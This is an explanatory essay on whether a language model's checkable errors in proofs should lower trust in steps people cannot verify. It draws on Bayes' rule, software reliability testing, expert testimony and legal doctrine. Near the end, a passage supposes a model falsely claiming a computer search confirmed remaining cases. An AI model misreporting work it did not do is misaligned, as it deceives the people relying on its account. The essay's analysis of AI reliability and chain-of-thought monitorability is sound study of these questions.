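# Whether a model's errors on steps people can check justify doubting its reasoning on steps they cannot

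## What does it mean that people cannot check a step, and what is in dispute?

AI systems now write proofs, analyses and pieces of research that people can only partly follow. The part they can follow occasionally contains a plain mistake, such as a wrong sign, a muddled definition, or a bad inference that a first-year student would catch. Some readers conclude that the rest of the work is unreliable too. Others reply that such mistakes are local, and that a wrong sign on page two is weak evidence about the difficult construction on page nine. Both sides usually agree that the work contains a mistake but disagree about what the mistake is evidence of.

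Most of the systems in question are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, that developers train to predict the next word of a text. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that further training then enables it to hold a conversation, write code or work through a hard mathematical problem. Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, which is text that resembles working on scratch paper. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that this began in 2022 as a prompting technique, when models gave better answers to simple logic and maths problems if users asked them to "think step by step". Since 2024 developers have trained models to do it unasked. Researchers also disagree about whether this text reflects the computation behind the answer.

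In a machine-checked proof, a computer checks every inference. Someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The reason to do this, according to Hales (2013), is that carefully built proof checkers make fewer errors than mathematicians do. People still have to agree that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. But a lot of AI mathematics is written in ordinary prose, without Lean. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question, in May 2026, Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean had played a part, and an OpenAI researcher answered that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

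### Four ways for a step to be uncheckable

A step is legible if a competent human reader can inspect it and judge it right or wrong, and uncheckable if no available human reader can.

Research on AI safety often uses "legible" in a weaker sense. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) counts a chain of thought as legible when a person can follow it, even if the reasoning is confused or wrong. *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* studies chains that fail even that test. The dispute over unseen errors needs the stronger sense, because people may understand a sentence such as "By the usual argument, the bound holds uniformly" and still be unable to tell whether it is true.

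There are four reasons why a step might end up out of reach.

A step may be too long for people to check. Nobody will go through every case behind "the remaining 40,000 cases are similar", even if none of them is difficult. Human mathematicians have tolerated this problem for decades. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians treat as a theorem although its proof contains many known errors and the repairs are far from finished. He also notes that referees often do not check even papers of ordinary length line by line.

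**The step is beyond any reader's knowledge.** A model might rest a step on theory that no living mathematician has learned. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) discuss the possibility, which they call speculative, of correct proofs "beyond the ken of human mathematicians", much as programs already play Go better than any human.

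**People cannot check a step that was never written down.** Emmons and colleagues measure "coverage", which is whether a chain of thought contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. On hard benchmark questions that five models had answered correctly, average coverage ran from about 95% to above 99%. The scorer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the five and gave its own chains the highest mark, though a rerun with Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the five, gave similar results. Gaps were therefore rare, at least where the answer was right, but they could still be large. Some chains from the model DeepSeek-R1 lacked most of the calculations. Even when a step is written down, outsiders may be unable to check it, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw chains of thought. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary.

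**There is no agreed standard.** Suppose a model's analysis of a trade policy contains the step "the loss to small farmers outweighs the gain to consumers". Every reader understands it, but two competent readers may have no common test for whether it is right. This problem is much rarer in mathematics, but it does occur. D'Alessandro mentions that mathematicians disagree about proofs by picture.

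It matters why people cannot check a step, because the remedies differ. If the step is too long, more readers or a translation into Lean can make it checkable, and Lean may also work if the step is too hard. If the step is missing, the model can try to supply it on request, though what it then writes may not be what produced the answer. If people have no standard for judging the step, no amount of reading or computing will settle it. A step that nobody can judge this year may also become checkable next year, and such cases are the best hope of finding out which camp is right.

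### A proof of thirty steps

Suppose a model writes a thirty-step proof, and a mathematician can check twenty of the steps. Nineteen look fine, but in step 7 the model moved a term to the other side of an equation without changing its sign. Neither she nor anyone she could ask can check the remaining ten steps. The question is how far she should trust those ten.

The argument for doubt runs as follows.

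1. The legible steps contain an elementary error.
2. The same system produced the uncheckable steps.
3. So the uncheckable steps deserve less trust than they would have deserved had the legible steps been clean.

Examples of such errors are not hard to find. The mathematician Terence Tao says that flawed AI proofs often look perfect on the surface, and that their errors are subtle until someone spots them, at which point "they're really stupid" (quoted in The Decoder, *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*). *Generative AI confidently wrong* (2026) describes a chatbot that was repeatedly asked whether one elementary argument was sound. It changed its answer from a qualified yes to no and back to yes, without being given any relevant new information.

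Note how modest the conclusion is. It says "less trust", which could mean a great deal less or hardly any less.

Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. A dead radio is weak evidence that a car's brakes are faulty, even though the same factory made both. The argument also needs the common-cause view, which holds that whatever let the sign error through was also at work on the other ten steps. For example, the model might habitually produce text that resembles algebra without keeping track of what the symbols stand for, and there would then be no reason to expect the defect to stop at step 7. The scientist and author Gary Marcus takes a similar view in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a June 2025 essay on Apple's much-disputed "Illusion of Thinking" paper. He does not want a general AI that fails to "carry the one" just because humans sometimes do, and he doubts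 that anyone will get safety without reliability.

The reply on behalf of local failure also has premises.

1. A model's errors belong to particular kinds of step, and a model can fail at one kind while doing well at another that people find harder.
2. The step that failed differs in kind from the uncheckable steps.
3. So the failure is little evidence about the uncheckable steps.

The claim about kinds of step is called jaggedness. According to The Yale Review, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in humans, but not in AI systems. If so, a reader who infers from a model's sign errors that its geometry is unreliable is applying to the model a rule of thumb she learned from students and colleagues.

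The claim that the failed step differs in kind from the ten steps nobody can check gets less attention and causes more difficulty, because it requires knowing what kind of steps those ten are. Sometimes one can tell without checking them. If our mathematician sees that step 24 is four pages of algebra, too long to verify, then a sign error in step 7 is directly relevant to whether she should trust it. If she sees that step 24 introduces an ingenious auxiliary object, the claim is more convincing. When a step was never written down, nobody can classify it, and the claim is based on a guess.

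If a model's abilities are jagged, so that a failure at one kind of step is little evidence about the others, then a success is little evidence too. Someone who holds this view strictly cannot cite the nineteen good steps as a reason to trust the ten. The trust has to come from elsewhere, most naturally from a record of results that somebody has verified. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes roughly this position. He told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do than about the reasons why they might only be able to do it. His claim differs from the local-failure reply because it recommends looking at the output and leaving the mechanism alone. It helps with the ten steps only if the verified results involved steps like them.

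Defenders of the models can also point out that human mathematicians often make mistakes. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, estimated that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect proofs or theorems, though he relied on the reviews of one unusually careful reader and knew of no other data. Greiffenhagen, writing on errors in the mathematical literature, cites a 1935 count of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Such errors did not lead people to discard the literature. The comparison is partly fair, but it assumes that human and model errors are alike, and Tao's complaint was that no human would have made the mistakes he had in mind.

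### Doubt about what?

When the mathematician says "I don't trust it any more", she may doubt only this conclusion, that the theorem has been proved. She may doubt the model on one kind of problem, proofs that involve long calculations with signs. Or she may doubt everything the model writes, even on history and chemistry.

An error's effect on the proof can be very different from its effect on her trust in the model. If the sign error sits in a side remark that the proof never uses, the conclusion is as well supported as before, and only the model's reputation suffers. If everything after step 7 depends on the error, the proof as written fails, but her opinion of the model may barely change if she already knew that it sometimes drops a sign.

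How widely the doubt should spread depends on how errors are distributed, and two common descriptions of language models disagree about this. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that human errors cluster at the edges of what someone knows, so one calculus mistake is probably accompanied by others, while language models make errors at seemingly random times, without clustering around topics. If that is right, the error in step 7 reflects the model's general error rate, and the mathematician has reason to doubt the whole system rather than its algebra in particular. If the model's abilities are jagged, the error reflects a weakness at one kind of problem, and the doubt should be limited to problems of that kind. Both descriptions reject the human pattern, but they cannot both be right about the same model. Schneier and Sanders were also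 writing in January 2025, and several generations of models have since replaced the ones they described.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a program could predict. But where mistakes had serious consequences, short interactions left people overconfident about the largest models.

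### A broken argument and an unreliable source

The sign error can damage the other steps in two quite different ways, and arguments about AI proofs often run them together.

If step 7 is wrong and step 12 uses its result, then step 12 is unsupported, however reliable its author is. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. It links each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it. A native error is a step that is wrong in itself, and an accumulation error is a step that is valid in itself but has at least one faulty premise. If step 7 is a native error, one can find the accumulation errors that result by following the links forward from it, without any theory of how the model works.

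A faulty step in a proof also does not always mean that the theorem must be given up. D'Alessandro calls an error fatal if it makes the argument incorrect as stated, and substantive if the fix would not be routine and immediately obvious to a typical expert. He calls a proof broken when it contains an error that is both. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but other mathematicians repaired them using his methods, and he kept the credit.

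A wrong sign is normally a trivial error, which a mathematician fixes by changing the plus to a minus. But the fix may not be so simple if a later step that she cannot check depends on it. Suppose the wrong sign is in step 7, and step 24 depends on step 7. If she cannot check step 24, she can correct the sign but cannot tell whether step 24 still holds. The experts who repaired Perelman's argument did not have this problem, because they could follow the argument.

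The other kind of damage is to the credibility of the source. Even if no other step depends on step 7, the error there is a reason to doubt whatever produced the proof. This doubt does not affect steps that the reader has checked for herself. Philosophers of mathematics call a proof transferable when an expert can become convinced of the theorem from the steps alone. *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* explains the appeal of such proofs, which is that the expert need not rely on the author's testimony. It therefore does not matter to the reader who or what wrote the nineteen good steps. She cannot check the other ten, so she can judge them only by the model's reliability.

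Small changes in that reliability add up. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, describes the received view that potential error grows with every step, just as a conjunction becomes less probable as it gets longer. If each of the ten uncheckable steps has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is about 90%. At 95% per step, it falls to about 60%. Yet if the mathematician were certain of the 99% rate and of the steps' independence, the sign error would not change her estimate for the ten steps, provided that none of them uses step 7, because she already expected occasional errors. The error counts against the source only to the extent that it changes her estimate of the rate or her belief that the steps are independent.

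## How much should one seen error raise the odds of an unseen one?

The sign error in step 7 matters to the ten uncheckable steps only if it changes what the mathematician should expect of them. Let E be the event that she finds an error in the twenty steps she can check, and let U be the event that at least one of the other ten steps is wrong. She can measure the change by comparing P(U), the probability she gave U at the start, with P(U | E), the probability of U given E.

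Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. The rule is then

odds of U after finding E = odds of U before × P(E | U) / P(E | not U)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio: how often an error like this turns up in proofs whose hidden part is wrong, divided by how often it turns up in proofs whose hidden part is sound. If the ratio is 4, odds of 0.43 become about 1.7, a probability of 63%. The odds don't change if the ratio is 1.

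The likelihood ratio depends on how much more often an error appears in unsound proofs than in sound ones, not on how stupid the error is. A glaring error that appears equally often in both has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence about the hidden steps, while a misplaced index might be strong evidence if it appears mostly in proofs that go wrong later. A ratio of 1 means that E and U are independent, so the disagreement between the two camps is about dependence. The ratio can also be below 1. If models made careless mistakes mainly when they had put their effort into the hard part, a wrong sign would slightly lower the odds of an unseen error.

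### Where dependence comes from

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or a third thing causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out the principle and its disputed counterexamples.

A seen error can cause an unseen one when a later step uses the faulty result, but also when no later step does. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. They named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet they made errors more and more often as the task continued. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record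 of the model's earlier answers to control how many were wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, and making the models larger did not remove it.

Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they reasoned in writing before each answer, even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models never referred to the earlier totals in their written reasoning, which may be why the wrong totals did no harm. Later steps in a proof usually do refer to earlier steps, so it is unclear how far this result should reassure someone reading one.

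Other evidence suggests that the parts of a task can fail separately. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which also uses Qwen3 models, measured several components of a task within the same runs. Inserting blocks of text into the context damaged local processing far less than it damaged a counter that the model wrote down and read back at every step. The tasks in both studies are very simple, so neither gives a likelihood ratio for a research proof.

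A common cause can make one event evidence of another. In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company usually eat together. On one night in ten the food is tainted, and each of them has an 80% chance of falling ill. On other nights the chance is 10%. Overall, each is ill on 17% of nights. But if we learn that he is ill, the chance that she is ill too rises to about 43%, even though neither infected the other. Once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that he is ill no longer changes the chance that she is.

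Even if both people are ill, there is only about an 88% chance that the food was tainted, because two people sometimes fall ill on the same night by coincidence. Likewise, a wrong sign and a wrong construction in the same proof would not establish that one defect caused both.

### One error, two answers

Suppose the mathematician thinks there is a 20% chance that she will find an error in the legible steps (P(E) = 0.20) and a 30% chance that the uncheckable steps contain one (P(U) = 0.30). These numbers are made up, as are all the proofs in this section.

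On the local-failure view, in its purest form, E and U are independent. She finds the error, and P(U | E) is still 0.30.

On the common-cause view, the system is sometimes in a bad state, in which it loses track of what its symbols stand for. Say this happens with probability 0.25. In the bad state the chance of a legible error is 0.65 and the chance of a hidden one is 0.75. In the good state the chances are 0.05 and 0.15. Within each state the two kinds of error are independent, as with the actors once we know about the food. The overall rates come out the same as before:

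P(E) = 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.20

P(U) = 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.30

But the errors now tend to arrive together:

P(E and U) = 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.1275

P(U | E) = 0.1275 / 0.20 ≈ 0.64

The likelihood ratio is about 4.1. Finding the sign error raises the probability of the bad state, which produces most hidden errors, from 0.25 to about 0.81. If she reads all twenty steps and finds nothing wrong, the probability of a hidden error is (0.30 − 0.1275) / 0.80, or about 0.22.

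If she gives each view a 50% chance of being right, she can average the two answers.

| Probability of a hidden error | Local-failure view | Common-cause view | Even credence in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After finding an error | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| After a clean reading | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The simple average is legitimate only because both views gave the seen error the same probability, 0.20, so the error leaves her credence in the two views at fifty-fifty. For the same reason, collecting elementary blunders does not by itself show that something is wrong with the models in general, since a believer in local failure expected just as many. The two views differ on the probability of an error in both parts, which is 0.06 on the local-failure view and about 0.13 on the common-cause view. Testing that difference requires paired cases, in which somebody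 grades the hidden part as well, and a single paired case would be only weak evidence.

### Clean readings have to count too

The table also shows that trust cannot only go down. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the underlying law *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, in an essay of that name. A probability before seeing the evidence must equal the average of the probabilities one would have afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. On the common-cause view:

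0.20 × 0.6375 + 0.80 × 0.2156 ≈ 0.30

The error raises the probability of U by about 0.34, and a clean reading lowers it by about 0.08. The drop is a quarter the size of the rise because clean readings are four times as common.

Yudkowsky's example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which a wicked life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a virtuous one, because witches were thought to like appearing virtuous. A reader of an AI proof can reason similarly, taking a wrong sign to show that the model does not understand algebra and a flawless page to show only that it imitates people who do. He would have reached the same conclusion whatever the page contained, so the page is not evidence for it. An enthusiast makes the same mistake in reverse if she credits the model for its clean pages and dismisses every error as isolated.

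A clean reading is weaker evidence, though, if the reader misses errors. Suppose the mathematician is tired and catches only half of the proofs that contain a legible error. On the common-cause view, finding an error still raises the probability of U to 0.64. But when she finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.26, because some of the proofs she passes contain legible errors she missed.

### Does a second argument help?

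A hidden error need not undermine the theorem if the proof reaches its conclusion by more than one route. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, use this to explain why mathematicians believe long proofs, even though small error rates add up along a single chain of steps. Real proofs are networks, in which independent lines of reasoning can support the same claim. With an error rate of 1% per step, a single chain of twenty steps fails about 18% of the time. Two independent chains of ten steps, either of which is enough to prove the theorem, both fail less than 1% of the time. Viteri and DeDeo also found that proofs consist of modules, groups of closely linked claims, which partly protect the claims inside from failures outside.

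A second argument helps much less, however, if a common cause can make both arguments fail. Suppose the hidden part of our proof offers two separate arguments for the theorem, each with a 30% chance of being wrong. On the local-failure view, the two arguments are independent, so both fail 9% of the time, whatever she has found in the legible steps. On the common-cause view, with the same two states as before, both fail about 16% of the time, and 46% of the time once she has found the sign error. On that view, a second argument from the same model helps least after she has found an error, which is when she most wants one.

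### Three errors are worse than one

A mathematician who finds three errors should worry more than one who finds a single error. The two-state model can't be used to calculate how much more, because its only input is whether there was an error. A better model uses the number of errors and gives every step the same unknown chance p of being wrong.

The beta distribution is a convenient way to express such uncertainty. Its two parameters, a and b, can be read as the numbers of wrong and right steps in imaginary past checks, which give an average error rate of a / (a + b). If she then checks n steps and finds r wrong, the parameters become a + r and b + n − r. To predict further steps, she averages over the possible values of p, which gives the beta-binomial model. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the same beta updating for testing language models on small sets of questions.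 The usual error bars fail on such sets, and they shrink to zero if a model gets every question right.

Suppose she starts with a = 1 and b = 19, which gives an average error rate of 5%. Before she reads anything, the chance that all ten uncheckable steps are right is 19/29, or about 66%. After she has checked her twenty steps, the chance is as follows.

| Errors found in 20 steps | Average error rate | Chance that all ten hidden steps are right |
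|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 39% |
| 5 | 15% | 23% |

She expected one error in twenty steps, so finding one leaves her average estimate of the error rate unchanged and lowers her confidence in the hidden steps only from 66% to 63%. If she had found no errors, her confidence would have risen to 80%. So two people may think they disagree when one says the error hardly changed their mind and the other says the hidden steps deserve much less trust than if the page had been clean, though both are right.

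This is still a common-cause model because the unknown p affects all thirty steps. Here p has many possible values instead of the two states in the earlier example.

### A long record

Suppose instead that she has already checked a thousand comparable steps by the same system and found ten wrong, so a = 10 and b = 990. The chance that the ten hidden steps are all correct is then about 91% if her twenty steps are all correct and 90% if one of them is wrong. The single error makes little difference because her record already leaves little doubt about p.

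*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) calculates how much testing a nuclear reactor's shutdown software needs if it fails during the test. The requirement was 99% confidence that the software failed less than once in a thousand demands. With no prior knowledge of the failure rate, testers would need to see 4,602 demands in a row without a failure. One failure raises the total to 6,635 demands, and two raise it to 8,402.

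One proposal was to fix the fault after a failure and then make the software pass the original test again, ignoring everything that came before. But under the statistical model, software that fails on its 1,000th demand must then complete 5,635 demands without a failure, about a thousand more than in the original test. The original test is strict enough only if the software ran for at least 2,033 demands before failing. People do something like this with AI systems when they ask a model to correct a sign error and then treat the corrected proof as a fresh start, even though the error is still evidence about the system that made it.

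A record can also make people too stubborn. If the mathematician with the thousand checked steps found five errors in the next twenty, the beta-binomial model would raise her mean estimate of the error rate only from 1% to about 1.5%. Yet on her assumptions, five or more errors in twenty steps should happen roughly three times in a million. She should conclude that this proof differs from the work behind her record. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which extends the method to answers with more grades than right and wrong, allows the reuse of earlier evidence "when justified". For a proof in a new field, or from a new version of the model, the main difficulty is deciding whether reuse is justified.

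### Errors that come back

Some errors recur whenever the same conditions do, unlike the random draws from an urn considered so far. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that engineers call the faults behind such errors systematic. If a program fails on a given input, it will fail on that input again until somebody removes the fault. Engineers still need probabilities to describe these failures, because nobody knows when that input will next occur.

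Suppose the model swaps a limit and an integral in step 7 where the rules do not allow it. This may be a slip, meaning an error that the model could avoid or recognise in other conditions, or the model may have the rule wrong. Say the mathematician thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance of a wrong rule, which would spoil every swap in this proof, and that a model with the right rule would still slip on one swap in twenty. After she sees one wrong swap, the chance that the model has the rule wrong rises from 5% to about 51%, and the chance that the next swap is wrong rises from just under 10% to about 54%.

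The doubt is severe, but it applies only to steps that use this rule. If step 24 swaps a limit and an integral, the error in step 7 is a serious reason to doubt it. If none of the hidden steps does so, the probability of a hidden error need not change. The local-failure view is right about this case, but it gives little reassurance if the uncheckable steps are of the kind that failed. She can also look for other uses of the rule among the legible steps. One correct swap under the same conditions would show that the rule is not always wrong, and would return the chance of failure at the next swap to 5%. This test is less conclusive for language models than for ordinary programs, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

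Littlewood also reports data on faults in large IBM systems. About a third of the faults would each cause trouble only once in about 5,000 years of running, while a few would do so about every nineteen months. This suggests that people tend to find the frequent ones first. If a model's defects vary in the same way, a defect that causes an error within twenty steps is more likely than most to cause another.

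### Why a rate is worth more than a striking mistake

The same error can imply very different error rates, depending on how many steps were checked. With a = 1 and b = 19 as before, one error in twenty steps leaves the average error rate at 5%. One error in two thousand steps lowers it to 0.1%, and the chance that ten further steps of the same kind are all correct is then about 99%.

A striking mistake can be informative if that kind of mistake almost never occurs in otherwise sound work. But to know that, someone has to count how often it occurs in both sound and unsound work. The striking mistakes people hear about are also a poor sample, because people hear about them only because they are striking.

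Comparing error rates across proofs also shows whether errors cluster, which a single error cannot show. Suppose a hundred proofs contain twenty errors that readers can see. If the errors are spread over twenty proofs, they look like ordinary background noise. If all twenty are in the same two proofs, the system was probably in a bad state when it wrote those two, and a reader who finds an error should be much more worried about the rest of that proof.

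An average over all steps can mislead, though, if some kinds of step have higher error rates than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small fraction of the tokens a model writes (the words and word fragments of its text) carry most of the long-range structure, and that errors concentrate there, while the rest have an error rate close to zero. The argument is theoretical and draws on several earlier studies. If something like it holds for proofs, nineteen correct steps of routine algebra are weak evidence about the one step the whole proof depends on, and the mathematician needs an error rate for steps of that kind.

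### Are these numbers invented?

It is reasonable to object to these figures. Nobody has measured a probability of 0.25 for the bad state, and writing 0.6375 to four decimal places does not make it better founded.

The usual reply is that invented numbers show which assumption the answer depends on. Changing the numbers tests this. If the overall rates stay at 0.20 and 0.30 but the legible steps distinguish less sharply between the states, with an error in 35% of bad-state proofs and 15% of good-state ones, P(U | E) falls from 0.64 to 0.41. If the original states are kept instead, each extra ten percentage points of credence she gives the common-cause view adds a little over three points to P(U | E). These changes affect only how often the two kinds of error occur together, not how often each occurs, yet they move the answer across the whole range from 0.30 to 0.64.

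One can also include doubt about the assumptions in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022) do this for software that has passed all its tests. They let the assessor state how much she doubts that the test results are independent, and derive bounds on the failure rate that hold despite that doubt. Splitting one's credence between the two views is a crude version of the same idea.

The reply does not fully answer the objection. In the reactor case, the utility had a simulator that produced realistic demands, and everyone agreed that they could tell whether the software had handled each one correctly. Nobody can tell whether an uncheckable step is correct, and the checkable steps may not be representative of the uncheckable ones, if only because the uncheckable ones are often harder. Littlewood warned that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in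 another, which is much like what the mathematician is trying to do.

But even if she doesn't name a number, she still makes a judgment about the likelihood ratio. She treats it as close to 1 if she goes on using the theorem exactly as before, and as very large if she throws the proof away because of one wrong sign, unless she already distrusted the hidden steps. Either way, she has assumed something about how errors in step 7 and step 24 are related, and a colleague can ask her to justify it.

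## How do we judge experts and machines whose work we cannot follow?

Patients, jurors and newspaper readers have long had to judge people whose work they cannot follow. Philosophers and courts have worked out when those judgments are reasonable, but their rules rely on facts about people that may not hold for a model.

### Believing on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If A has evidence for a claim and B has good reasons to think so, then B has good reasons to believe the claim, even if he could never follow the evidence. B's reasons are about A's competence, so they don't strengthen the case for the claim itself.

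Much of modern science depends on people relying on evidence they do not have themselves. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, whose team examined more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* accepts this dependence but avoids the paradox of knowledge without evidence by arguing that people who rely on experts do have evidence.

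According to Hardwig, a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. In the physics case it does, because somebody on the team did the work behind each number. For the ten steps our mathematician cannot check, the chain ends with the model, and the dispute is about whether the model had good grounds for them.

Hardwig also thinks that a layman who spots an apparent flaw in an expert's reasoning should let the expert decide whether it is one. The layman can still refuse to defer for reasons to do with the expert personally, such as bias, dishonesty or pressure from colleagues. Such reasons matter less between equals, who can test each other's arguments directly. The mathematician is the model's equal on step 7, where she can tell for herself that the sign is wrong, but she is a layman on step 24.

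### What a novice can find out

Hardwig described a layman's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice can often find out quite a lot about them. For example, someone might describe the make and colour of each passing car to you while you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed. If you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold, you can stop believing him without knowing anything about cars.

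Goldman lists five things a novice can use to judge experts who disagree: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments by third parties, evidence of bias, and track records.

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help because many of the statements in them are esoteric, meaning that they belong to the expert's field and the novice cannot tell whether they are true. He can assess only the exoteric statements. He may still be able to judge how well the experts perform in debate. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never rebuts hers, she probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide to expertise, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. They are an even poorer guide with language models, which write fluently about almost anything.

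Agreement among experts can also mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add nothing to his word. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that when expert X believes a hypothesis H, agreement from expert Y is further evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

This matters if the mathematician asks a second copy of the model to review the ten steps. Before reading anything, she gave them a 70% chance of being sound. Suppose a copy would approve them 95% of the time if they were sound and 90% of the time if they were not, because it tends to miss what the original missed. Its approval then raises her estimate only to 71%. Approval from a reviewer with the same 95% rate for sound steps, but only a 25% rate for unsound ones, would raise it to 90%. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that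 Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not generally true. In this example the copy does add a little, because it sometimes catches an error that the original missed.

Novices can often detect bias more easily than incompetence. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies that announce their own models' proofs also have an obvious conflict of interest.

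Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past claims because a statement is esoteric, or beyond a person's ability to judge, only relative to that person's position, which can change. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can see that a car runs again after a mechanic has fixed it. If a person is repeatedly right about such things in advance, especially when there were many possible answers, luck is unlikely to be the explanation.

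By this standard, the nineteen good steps are a weak track record, since the mathematician could judge them as soon as she read them. She would learn more if the model had produced a lemma in May that nobody could check, and somebody had verified it in September. She would also learn more from a lemma that turned out false in September than from a wrong sign. But a novice who can see an eclipse usually cannot see that a lemma is true, so he still has to rely on other experts or a computer check. Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally get a track record. His example is jurors, who cannot leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's past.

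### False in one thing

Courts have a maxim for extending doubt from one of a witness's statements to the rest, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). In seventeenth-century England the rule was mandatory, so a witness who had lied about one matter lost all credit. By the early nineteenth century, English judges were telling juries that they could draw this inference but did not have to. American courts moved the same way, and the Seventh Circuit held in *Shecil v. United States* (1915) that the maxim concerns only the weight of testimony and that jurors who catch a witness in a deliberate lie need not reject everything else he told them.

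Enying Li sought asylum, saying that she had suffered religious persecution in China and, separately, a forced abortion. She said she had never been baptised because newcomers to her church had to wait six to twelve months, but she had attended for nineteen months. She also gave conflicting accounts of her passport. The immigration authorities disbelieved her about the church and, for that reason, about the abortion. In *Li v. Holder* (2013), Judge Bea upheld the decision because both claims depended on her word. He said the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" applies to material and conscious falsehoods, but should not be applied to a claim that rests on a provable fact, such as having two children, because the witness's truthfulness then makes no difference.

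Judge Posner (2007), in *Kadia v. Gonzales*, was much more critical of the maxim. An immigration judge had suspected Henry Kadia, an asylum seeker from Cameroon, of forging an affidavit because both the affidavit and Kadia's own statement used "die heart" for "diehard". Posner noted that this is a common variant in Cameroon. He faulted the immigration judge for failing to separate material lies from innocent mistakes and harmless exaggerations, and quoted the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who had called the maxim "primitive psychology". Posner sent the case back because nobody could know what the immigration judge would have decided without making those errors, but he did not conclude that Kadia was telling the truth. Despite such criticism, the First Circuit has held that the REAL ID Act, which is newer than the law applied in *Kadia*, gives immigration judges discretion to use the maxim.

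Bea and Posner disagree about how useful the maxim is, but both distinguish lies from mistakes. A deliberate lie shows that the witness is willing to deceive, which could affect anything else he says. A sign error in a model's work is more like Kadia's spelling, a mistake that isn't evidence of deceit.

Some errors in AI proofs are closer to the lies, though. Suppose the model writes that a computer search has confirmed the remaining cases, and the mathematician discovers that no search took place. Whether or not a language model can intend anything, it has given her a false assurance about work she could not see, and she has only its assurance for the ten steps as well. This should worry her far more than the sign error, even if the search would have found nothing wrong.

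### Newspapers, lottery tickets and Bible codes

In *Why Speculate?*, the novelist Crichton (2002) applies the same maxim to newspapers, though their errors are often honest mistakes. He describes a reader who finds that an article on a subject he knows well is full of errors, and may even have cause and effect reversed, but who then turns to the foreign news and believes it. Crichton calls this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

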